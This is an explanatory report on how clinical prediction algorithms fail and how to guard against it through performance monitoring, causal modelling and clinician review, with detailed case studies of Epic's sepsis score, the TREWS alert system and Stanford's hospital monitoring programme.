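# Safeguards for clinical AI: monitoring performance, modelling causes and keeping clinicians in the loop

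## How clinical algorithms fail, and three ways to guard against it

A clinical algorithm is software that turns patient data into a risk score, a finding, a diagnosis or a recommendation for care. A typical example is a risk score for sepsis, the life-threatening reaction to an infection. The software calculates the score from a hospital patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score reaches a threshold. Its developers searched the records of past patients for the combination of measurements that best separated those who developed sepsis from those who did not. An image reader marks suspected tumours or bleeds on new scans, and developers build it in much the same way, from scans that radiologists have already labelled. A language model learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. It can take a clinician's note of a visit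 and return a warning that the prescribed drug does not suit the diagnosis.

Clinical AI is now common in American hospitals. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. They estimate that 70% used AI to predict the course or risks of inpatients, 55% to help interpret images and 54% for decision support, which includes both language models and older predictive tools. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, but only 17% used it to help with a diagnosis.

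A program can pass its tests and still fail in use, and part of the reason lies in what the tests measure.

### What the accuracy figures mean

A hospital might run a sepsis risk score on 10,000 admissions, of which 330 (3.3%) involve sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the score has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the score flags, so it finds 198 of the 330 and misses 132. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, so it wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,670, or 967 patients.

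| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 198 | 967 | 1,165 |
| No alert | 132 | 8,703 | 8,835 |
| Total | 330 | 9,670 | 10,000 |

Clinicians receive 1,165 alerts, and 198 of them are right. That share, 17%, is the positive predictive value (PPV). It looks poor beside a specificity of 90% because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 29 to one, and a tenth of a very large group is still a lot of people. The general formula is

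PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. Move the same score to a unit where 20% of patients have sepsis, keep its sensitivity and specificity fixed, and the PPV rises to 60%. Nothing about the score has changed. The plain percentage of correct answers is no better as a guide. The score is right about 8,901 of the 10,000 admissions, or 89%, whereas a program that never raised an alert would be right about 96.7% of them.

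Lowering the alert threshold catches more sepsis but raises more false alarms. Where to set it depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a needless alert, which is a medical rather than statistical question and depends on the particular decision.

Two further measures, AUROC and calibration, need no threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a patient with the outcome scores higher than one without it. It measures only how well the score ranks patients, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing and 1 perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates, so that of patients given a 20% risk, about 20% have the outcome. A score can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If every risk from a well-calibrated score is halved, the AUROC doesn't change, because the patients stay in the same order, but a patient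 whose real risk is 20% is now given 10% and may fall below the threshold for treatment. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, calibration is the measure that studies of machine-learning models most often leave out.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends concentrating on ranking, calibration and clinical utility, which is whether decisions are better on average with the model than without it. Utility is the hardest of the three to establish, and good ranking and calibration do not guarantee it.

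### Dataset shift

An algorithm's accuracy figures apply to the data on which they were measured. Dataset shift is a difference between the data an algorithm learned from and the data it is now used on. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) sort its common causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. One of them had dealt with such a shift as chair of the University of Michigan committee that switched off the widely used Epic sepsis score in April 2020, after COVID-19 altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis.

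*Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes less dramatic cases. One program, which predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs, suddenly performed worse after a change of data-management software. The new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently, which broke the relationships the program relied on. Another algorithm, which predicted how patients with rheumatoid arthritis would fare, performed worse because of a change in setting. Its AUROC was 0.91 on data from the university hospital where it was developed and 0.74 at a public hospital.

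Behaviour is the least obvious source, since the patients themselves may not have changed. When the administrators of Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and reported mortality among those patients fell. Testers would now judge an algorithm from before the change against a different ground truth, meaning the answers they treat as correct. Doctors' habits also affect the data. One study in the supplement found that, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time a doctor ordered the test mattered more in a predictive model than the result did. A hospital that starts ordering a test routinely for everyone can therefore raise its patients' risk scores even if none of them are sicker.

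*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) separates three kinds of change that can reduce an algorithm's accuracy: changes in the inputs (older patients, say), in how common the outcome is, and in the relationship between inputs and outcome. The repair depends on which has occurred. The Michigan case was a change in the relationship, because a fever of 39 degrees no longer meant the same thing as before.

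### Correlations that are not causes

Algorithms of this kind find patterns that accompanied an outcome in past data, whether or not those patterns have anything to do with the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays using the approach of recently published models, with positive and negative images from different sources. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from new hospitals. They had relied partly on the style of the left-right markers, the position of the patient and the edges of the image, all of which differed between the sources. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* treats it as a problem that extends well beyond COVID-19 and that more data does not necessarily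 solve.

Moving the algorithm to another hospital tends to expose a shortcut like that. Other false correlations hold up in repeated tests and mislead only when someone uses them to choose a treatment. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes blood-pressure drugs, the model gives a risk of 11%. If the entry for the drugs is changed to "no" and everything else stays the same, the risk is 8%. This difference does not mean that she should stop taking the drugs.

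A causal diagram, which joins variables with arrows to show which affects which, explains what happened. The variables here are past high blood pressure, drug treatment and heart disease. One arrow runs from past high blood pressure to drug treatment, because it is the reason doctors prescribe, and another runs to heart disease, because it damages the arteries. A third runs from drug treatment to heart disease. The woman's doctor wants to know only about this last effect, but the data mix it with the influence of past high blood pressure, and the model had no record of earlier episodes with which to separate the two. This is called confounding, a misleading association between two things that arises because they share a cause.

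The error can be large even when the choice of treatment makes no difference to survival. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) presents a diagram of the same shape for early lung cancer. Age affects both survival and the choice of treatment, since older patients are less likely to have surgery and more likely to have radiotherapy. In an invented example, 70 of 100 younger patients and 40 of 100 older patients survive five years, whichever treatment they have. Surgeons operate on 80 of the younger patients and 20 of the older ones, and the rest have radiotherapy. Of the 100 surgical patients, 64 survive (56 younger and 8 older), compared with 46 of the 100 who have radiotherapy (14 younger and 32 older). Surgery therefore appears to raise five-year survival by 18 percentage points, although it is no better than radiotherapy in this example.

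The gap disappears among patients of the same age. Comparing them gives the risk under a named treatment, which is the chance of an outcome if a patient were to receive that treatment, as opposed to whatever care past patients received. In this example, an older patient's risk of death is 60% under either surgery or radiotherapy. For the whole group, half young and half old, the risk is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 60% = 45% under either treatment, although the raw death rates were 36% and 54%.

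An ordinary risk score that ignores treatment estimates something different, which van Geloven and colleagues call risk "under current care". This is the outcome to expect if doctors keep treating people as they did when the data were collected. It can be a good forecast for planning a ward or telling a patient what to expect, but it is a poor basis for changing treatment because it assumes that treatment will not change. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a review of that field, notes that most available models are still of this type.

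Adding more variables does not reliably fix the problem and can make it worse. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model of COVID-19 deaths among more than 17 million British adults in which current smokers seemed to be at lower risk than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, and holding that disease constant probably hid part of the harm of smoking. The model's developers had warned against a causal reading, but policy-makers in France still nearly left smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people. Analysts can use the diagram to decide which variables to adjust for and which to leave out.

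### Outputs that change care, and people who use them badly

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about a patient can change the outcome, because it affects what doctors do. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical case of a self-fulfilling prediction. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted survival is at least 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get the machine and dies. Similar patients also go without it and die, and when developers retrain the model on these deaths, its estimate for such patients falls to 0%.

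In the other case, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the records show a false alarm. Suppose 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 40% and treatment prevents half of the expected events. The model predicted 40 events but only 20 occur, so anyone checking its calibration would conclude that it overestimates risk by a factor of two.

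Because of this, the accuracy measures above can make a model look accurate when it leads doctors to withhold useful treatment, and inaccurate when it prompts them to save lives.

The remaining failure comes mostly from how clinicians respond to the output, not from its quality. In the worked example, about five alerts in six are false, and a nurse who has noticed this may stop opening them, including the 198 that are correct. The opposite fault is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. There is little direct evidence of how these problems affect routine care. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases up to February 2026 for empirical studies of clinical AI after the development stage and included only 18. The problems in those studies included signs of automation bias, extra workload,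 and tools that did not fit the way clinicians worked.

### What testing before approval leaves out

Regulators may not catch most of these failures before a product reaches patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, and four of those 34 turned out to have retrospective designs. Twelve had posted results. For only three devices (0.2% of the total) had a trial evaluated outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices, and only three of those had a registered trial.

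Most of these products reach the market by a route known as 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale but does not require a new trial. The older device may not have had a trial either, so a series of products can reach the market without trial evidence.

Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that their count has limits. They worked from public registers, so they may have missed studies that companies did not disclose, and they did not search systematically for unregistered ones. They also did not compare AI with other medical devices, which may do no better. A device without a registered trial may still have been tested. But the kind of testing matters, because a study of accuracy alone cannot show whether clinicians ignore the output or treat the wrong people because of it. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main result was diagnostic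 accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health.

More accuracy testing would not be enough. Testing a model on images from a second hospital exposes some shortcuts but misses others. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning carried over from one collection of X-rays to the other, so a model could exploit them in both. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a model can predict correctly in a new group of patients, under a protocol fixed in advance, and still do harm once doctors use it to guide treatment. They recommend trials that randomly give some groups of clinicians access to the model and not others, then compare their patients' outcomes.

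Even a trial like that tests only one version of a program, at particular hospitals over a limited period. By the time it ends, the manufacturer may be selling a later version, and the hospitals' software, patients or habits will have changed. An earlier analysis of 950 cleared AI devices, cited by Abulibdeh and colleagues, linked 6% to recalls, and nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

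### Three safeguards

Performance monitoring, the most direct answer to dataset shift, means repeatedly measuring a deployed algorithm's inputs, outputs, accuracy and effects, with rules for acting on the results. Feng and colleagues propose borrowing the control chart from factory quality control. A hospital plots a figure over time, such as the share of admissions that a sepsis score flags each week, with limits around its normal range. In the worked example that share is about 12%. If it jumps to 20%, staff can start looking for the cause before anyone knows which patients had sepsis. Tighter limits catch problems earlier but produce more false alarms about the algorithm, so the hospital again has to decide where to set a threshold.

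Monitoring can also expose a shortcut once it stops working, and it can detect poor use if the hospital records what clinicians did after each alert. But measuring accuracy requires knowing the actual outcomes, and some, such as death or a second cancer, may not be known for months or years. Also, when the algorithm's output changes care, the figures on the chart are no longer a fair test of the algorithm, as with the patients whose blood pressure never fell.

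Modelling causes instead of correlations addresses that second difficulty, as well as confounding. Developers first draw a causal diagram, then estimate the patient's risk under each treatment the doctor is considering. A prediction of what would happen without treatment does not become wrong because more people are treated, although it becomes harder to check. Unless the data come from a randomised trial, this approach assumes that the developers have measured every important common cause of treatment and outcome, which the data alone cannot confirm. If they doubt this assumption, they can at least calculate how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to overturn the result. Causal modelling does not help when a nurse has stopped opening the alerts.

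In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person reviews, confirms or can override an algorithm's output in individual cases before it affects care. A doctor who can see that a patient's fever comes from a virus can dismiss a false sepsis alert even if the score's developers never foresaw the error, whether it came from dataset shift or a bad correlation. Finlayson and colleagues also rely on clinicians for early warning, and want hospitals to make it easy for them to report an algorithm whose output has begun to conflict with their judgement. But review does not reduce errors if the reviewer accepts whatever appears on the screen. Its success therefore depends a good deal on which cases reviewers see, how much time they have, and whether they assess the patient before or after seeing the algorithm's output.

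## The Epic sepsis score: testing a purchased model on local patients

Epic Systems sells software that holds the medical records of 54% of patients in the United States, according to its chief executive, cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). In 2018 the company added a sepsis score to the software. The score runs from 0 to 100, and the software recalculates it every 15 to 20 minutes for each patient in the hospital. Epic built the first version on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The encounters dated from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It used 50 inputs, including vital signs, laboratory results, past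 hospital visits and medication orders, according to the company's nursing director in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*.

Every hospital that used the score got the same weights, whatever its patients were like, but could set its own alert threshold. Epic recommended a threshold from five to eight, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose six. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the score by 2021, when researchers at Michigan published their test of it.

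### Too many alerts in the spring of 2020

Three to four weeks after the hospital at Michigan admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported that the Epic sepsis score was alerting far too often, and the hospital paused it in April 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, using a threshold of six and at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert on an average day, compared with 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) three weeks after it.

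Part of that rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which kept healthier patients at home. But if the number of alerting patients had stayed at 953, their share would have reached only 14%. The rest of the rise came from new alerts, which increased by 43% a day even though the hospitals had a third fewer patients.

It is less clear that the extra alerts were wrong. Finlayson and colleagues plausibly blamed a change in what a fever indicated, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which the score ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as patients without it. If so, the score still ranked patients about as well as before, but its fixed alert threshold no longer suited the patients in hospital. Michigan did not have to settle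 this before acting, because its nurses were short of time and the routine that followed an alert assumed a bacterial infection.

### Michigan's test and Epic's reply

The 2021 test covered 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the threshold of six, the score raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). The PPV was 12%, so staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert.

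Doctors were already treating most of the patients the score caught. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 alerts.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Its main objection was to the threshold. Epic argued that a score of six would suit a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, but that ward doctors and nurses should have a higher threshold, and that each hospital needs to tune the setting before going live. It also said that clinicians might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

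The point about thresholds is only partly fair. Michigan's committee had chosen six, which was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than two-thirds of sepsis cases, and it would not have changed the AUROC.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures arose largely because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was mistaken, but he thought Epic had answered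 a question of little use to a hospital, because clinicians sometimes miss sepsis and a score trained on the cases they recognised will tend to miss the same ones.

Researchers then studied more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals to see whether Michigan was unusual. The score did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, as Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, and these hospitals have the most to gain from a good warning.

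### How a doctor's suspicion gets into the score

A doctor examines a patient at 2:00, suspects an infection, and orders a blood culture, an antibiotic and a test for lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen. At 2:15 the software recalculates the patient's score. Its inputs include medication orders, so the score rises above six and triggers an alert. The patient first meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 2:50, when the laboratory results come back. A researcher who compares the time of the alert with the time the criteria were met will credit the score with 35 minutes' warning, even though the doctor suspected an infection 15 minutes before the alert.

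This is label leakage, where a model's inputs contain information that depends on the outcome it is meant to predict. To measure how much of the first version's accuracy came from leakage, Kamran and colleagues studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They used the highest score in each hospitalisation up to a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier.

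| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any order that suggested suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate, and in 85% of the sepsis cases at least one was placed before the patient met the sepsis criteria. An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. When the team looked at one kind of order at a time, excluding scores after a blood culture order lowered the AUROC to 0.53, while excluding scores after a fluid order hardly changed it (0.61). That fits the explanation, since doctors order blood cultures when they already suspect an infection.

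Leakage does not explain the whole drop. Any model would do worse early in a stay, when the record contains less information and the patient looks less ill. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's score fell by 0.15. This suggests, very roughly, that more than half of the drop in Epic's score came from the difficulty of early prediction and the rest from leakage of doctors' suspicions. The practical result for a hospital is much the same, because neither model could pick out patients whom doctors had not yet noticed.

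The study covered one hospital, and an order for lactate is an imperfect sign of what a doctor was thinking. But its findings help explain why Epic's score made little difference to how soon septic patients got antibiotics in an emergency-department study of just over 200 patients, reported by The Hospitalist (2022).

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic had started work on a replacement in February 2021, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, and released it in 2022. The new model consists of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before. Epic trained it on the international Sepsis-3 definition, under which a patient has sepsis if clinicians suspect an infection (they have taken a culture and given antibiotics) and a standard score of organ function worsens by at least two points. Hospitals can also retrain the model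 on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test. It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had retrained the model locally before turning it on. Version 1 kept running silently, so the researchers could compare the two versions on the same patients. To make the sites comparable, they found the score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

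| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate among those analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median stay, days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians recognised sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
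| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%, and version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. Version 2's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Among the cases it caught, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. On this evidence, Epic had largely fixed the problem that Kamran and colleagues found.

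There are two reasons to discount these figures somewhat. The model is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Epic advises hospitals to ignore its scores until then. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and the score could have given no usable warning for them. The Sepsis-3 definition is also partly circular because it requires a culture and antibiotics. A septic patient whom nobody treated does not count as missed, and a clinician who responds to a false alarm by ordering both may help turn it into a recorded case. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

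The row of thresholds matters most to a hospital about to install the software. If Michigan copied Emory's setting of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer, since two-fifths of its septic patients never reached even 14. If Emory copied Michigan's 14, its staff would get many more alerts than they need to reach the same sensitivity. The score is not a probability, so a 20 does not mean a 20% risk of sepsis at any hospital. After local retraining, a 20 at one hospital and a 20 at another come from, in effect, different models.

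The same sensitivity can also produce different rates of false alarms at different hospitals. For every 1,000 encounters, the score would flag about 190 patients at Michigan to catch 25 with sepsis, and about 50 at MetroHealth to catch 11. MetroHealth's PPV is higher because the score flags only 4% of its patients without sepsis, compared with 17% at Michigan. This difference outweighs the effect of MetroHealth's sepsis rate, which is less than half of Michigan's and would by itself lower its PPV.

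Much of that difference probably comes from the mix of patients at each site. The AUROC is highest at Emory and MetroHealth, where the median stay was only 0.2 days, so most encounters there were probably emergency visits lasting a few hours. It is much easier to tell a septic patient from someone with a sprained wrist than from a transplant patient with a fever and failing kidneys, and Michigan and Oregon, which are referral centres, have more patients like the latter.

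In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained version 2 of the model on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in the north-eastern United States, without showing the scores to anyone. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Two-thirds of all the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. The overall figure could therefore badly mislead a hospital that wants the score for its wards, even if it came from the hospital's own patients.

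The model's measured performance also depends on the definition of sepsis. With the same model and patients, Dutta and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses to judge hospitals and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. At one threshold, the PPV was 11% under Sepsis-3, 7% under Medicare's definition and 6% under the CDC's. They also repeated the check for whether clinicians' suspicion of sepsis had leaked into the scores. They mostly found that it had not, although the Sepsis-3 AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

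### Counting patients or counting alerts

Nearly all the figures so far are based on one prediction per hospital stay. But the software produces a new score every 15 minutes, and clinicians receive alerts one at a time. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data by hospital stay and by individual prediction. The data covered 31,951 hospitalisations at three Tufts hospitals near Boston, where version 2 was running silently without local retraining. They used Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25.

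Suppose a patient arrives on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday afternoon. The score is above 25 for much of Monday, drops on Tuesday, and rises again three hours before the sepsis begins. In the per-patient analysis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so this patient counts as one success and Monday's alerts are ignored. In the per-prediction analysis, they started two hours after admission and, every hour, took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight, so all of Monday's alerts count as false alarms.

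The AUROC was 0.86 per patient, with six false alerts for each true one, but only 0.62 per prediction, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

The per-patient figure makes the model look good for reasons unrelated to the model itself. The analysis uses scores from the eight hours before onset, and a nurse caring for the patient doesn't know when onset will be. For patients without sepsis, it uses the highest score of the entire stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The typical septic patient stayed almost a week. The mix of patients also raises the figure. Among those over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases, the per-patient AUROC was 0.75.

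The figure of 0.62 is lower than others have found. Dutta and colleagues also scored each prediction separately, with the same eight-hour horizon, and got 0.84. Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. Local retraining may account for some of the gap. The method probably accounts for some too, because Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate AUROCs for each hour of the stay, which excludes any accuracy the model gains from sepsis being more common on the first day than the third. The studies are much closer on the burden of alerts. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis beginning in the next 12 hours.

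The right count depends on how the hospital uses the alert. If a flag puts a patient on a list for closer observation during the whole stay, the per-patient count is reasonable, and by Wong and colleagues' figures between one in eight and one in four flags would be correct. If a nurse has to stop and assess the patient immediately at every alert, the relevant figure is 24 false alerts for each true one, which a ward seems unlikely to sustain.

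Hospitals usually reduce the number of alerts by muting the software for some hours after it flags a patient, so that it sends no more alerts about that patient. Wong and colleagues recommend this because an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts in their simulation. However, muting does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that patients who will develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early on, and the software is then silent during the hours when a warning would be useful. The simulation may overstate the harm, since a nurse who assessed the patient at the first alert may well keep monitoring them during the silence. A hospital should still test the score with its muting rule switched on, because it will use the two together.

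### Whether sepsis alerts save lives

A sepsis alert helps only if it leads someone to treat a patient sooner, which an AUROC cannot measure. The best-known attempt to test for this effect concerns a different product, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed from research at Johns Hopkins University. Bayesian Health, founded by the Johns Hopkins computer scientist Suchi Saria, sells it. Cleveland Clinic (2025), a customer, summarises the published results as a sensitivity of 82%, a lead time of 5.7 hours, and confirmation by a physician in one case in three. The last figure is somewhat higher than the PPVs of 13% to 26% that Wong and colleagues found for Epic's second version, though a physician's confirmation is a different standard from the sepsis criteria.

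The evidence on deaths comes from five hospitals where the system monitored 590,736 patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that the researchers focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the alert had identified before anyone gave antibiotics. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they did not. Another review, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, cites this as evidence that such alerts can improve outcomes.

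Every patient in that comparison had an alert, though. The comparison is between fast and slow responses, and clinicians do not respond fast or slowly at random. A doctor will confirm an alert within minutes for a patient with pneumonia and a high fever, because the case is obvious. If the patient has heart failure, cancer and blood pressure that has been low all week, the alert is puzzling, so the doctor hesitates, and the patient is more likely to die whatever anyone does. An understaffed ward at night could also produce both slow responses and more deaths. This is the same kind of confounding that made surgery look better than radiotherapy in the earlier example. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and how they presented, but medical records contain little about staffing or how confusing a case looked at the bedside. Even if quick treatment explains the whole 3.3 points,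 the study cannot show how many of those patients would have been treated just as quickly without an alert.

The FDA (2026) cleared the system on 30 April. Hospitals have adopted many sepsis tools without FDA review (MedCity News, *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives*, 2026), so this system has had more scrutiny than those. But the clearance was a 510(k), which rests on equivalence to an existing device. Innolitics, which catalogues such filings, lists a validation study of 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, in which the device flagged 79.4% of encounters with sepsis and correctly did not flag 89.5% of those without. The listing gives the target as a lower confidence limit above 80% for both figures, and the first figure missed it, with a lower limit of 74.2%. These figures measure how well the device detects sepsis and do not measure its effect on survival.

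The most relevant randomised trial tested the first version of Epic's model in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. Of 598 patients with sepsis, 285 had a flag in their record and an automatic message sent to a pharmacist, and 313 had the usual care. The flag and message cut the median time from arrival to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in that group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under usual care. This is surprisingly good given the model's poor record elsewhere, and the pharmacist may be the reason. Even a flag that only repeats what a doctor already suspects can get antibiotics to the patient sooner if it reaches the person who prepares them. However, the trial tested the flag and message together, so their effects can't be separated.

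Another trial, in a Thai hospital, randomised clusters of patients to a machine-learning alert. The share of septic patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. An October 2026 review, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions*, includes one randomised study of sepsis monitoring that found lower mortality and another that found no material effect.

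A 2024 meta-analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, combined 18 studies of alerts of all kinds and found a 19% lower risk of death when they were used. But studies that compare a hospital before and after it installs an alert need particular caution, because the alert can change who counts as septic. If 20 of 100 septic patients die, mortality is 20%. If an alert then leads doctors to record 25 milder cases as well, one of whom dies, mortality drops to 17% even though nobody is better off. Dutta and colleagues raise this objection to a before-and-after study of Epic's score that reported 44% lower odds of death.

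Mortality may also have been falling anyway. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a study of 718,000 patients in four English hospital groups, found that the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after hospitals introduced sepsis screening. Once the researchers allowed for the existing trend, the improvement remained in two of the three groups that had introduced a screening tool.

Alerts probably get antibiotics to some patients sooner, especially when the alert goes to someone whose job is to act on it. The effect on deaths is uncertain for all of these products, and more so for Epic's second version. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure that effect and, like Dutta and colleagues, they call for research on whether the new score improves patients' outcomes.

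## Stanford's hospital monitoring programme and its check on a brain-bleed detector

Michigan's test of the Epic score used admissions from 2018 and 2019, and the results came out in 2021. A hospital that runs dozens of algorithms can't wait two years to learn that one of them has gone wrong, so it needs its own routine monitoring. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme that Stanford Health Care, Stanford University's hospital system in California, has set up to do this.

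The programme monitors system integrity, performance and impact. System integrity means that the software runs without errors and that changes elsewhere in the hospital's computer systems haven't broken it. Performance means that its output stays accurate as medical practice changes. Impact means that clinicians and patients still benefit from it. A sepsis score, for example, may run without errors and rank patients well but fail on impact because nurses ignore its alerts.

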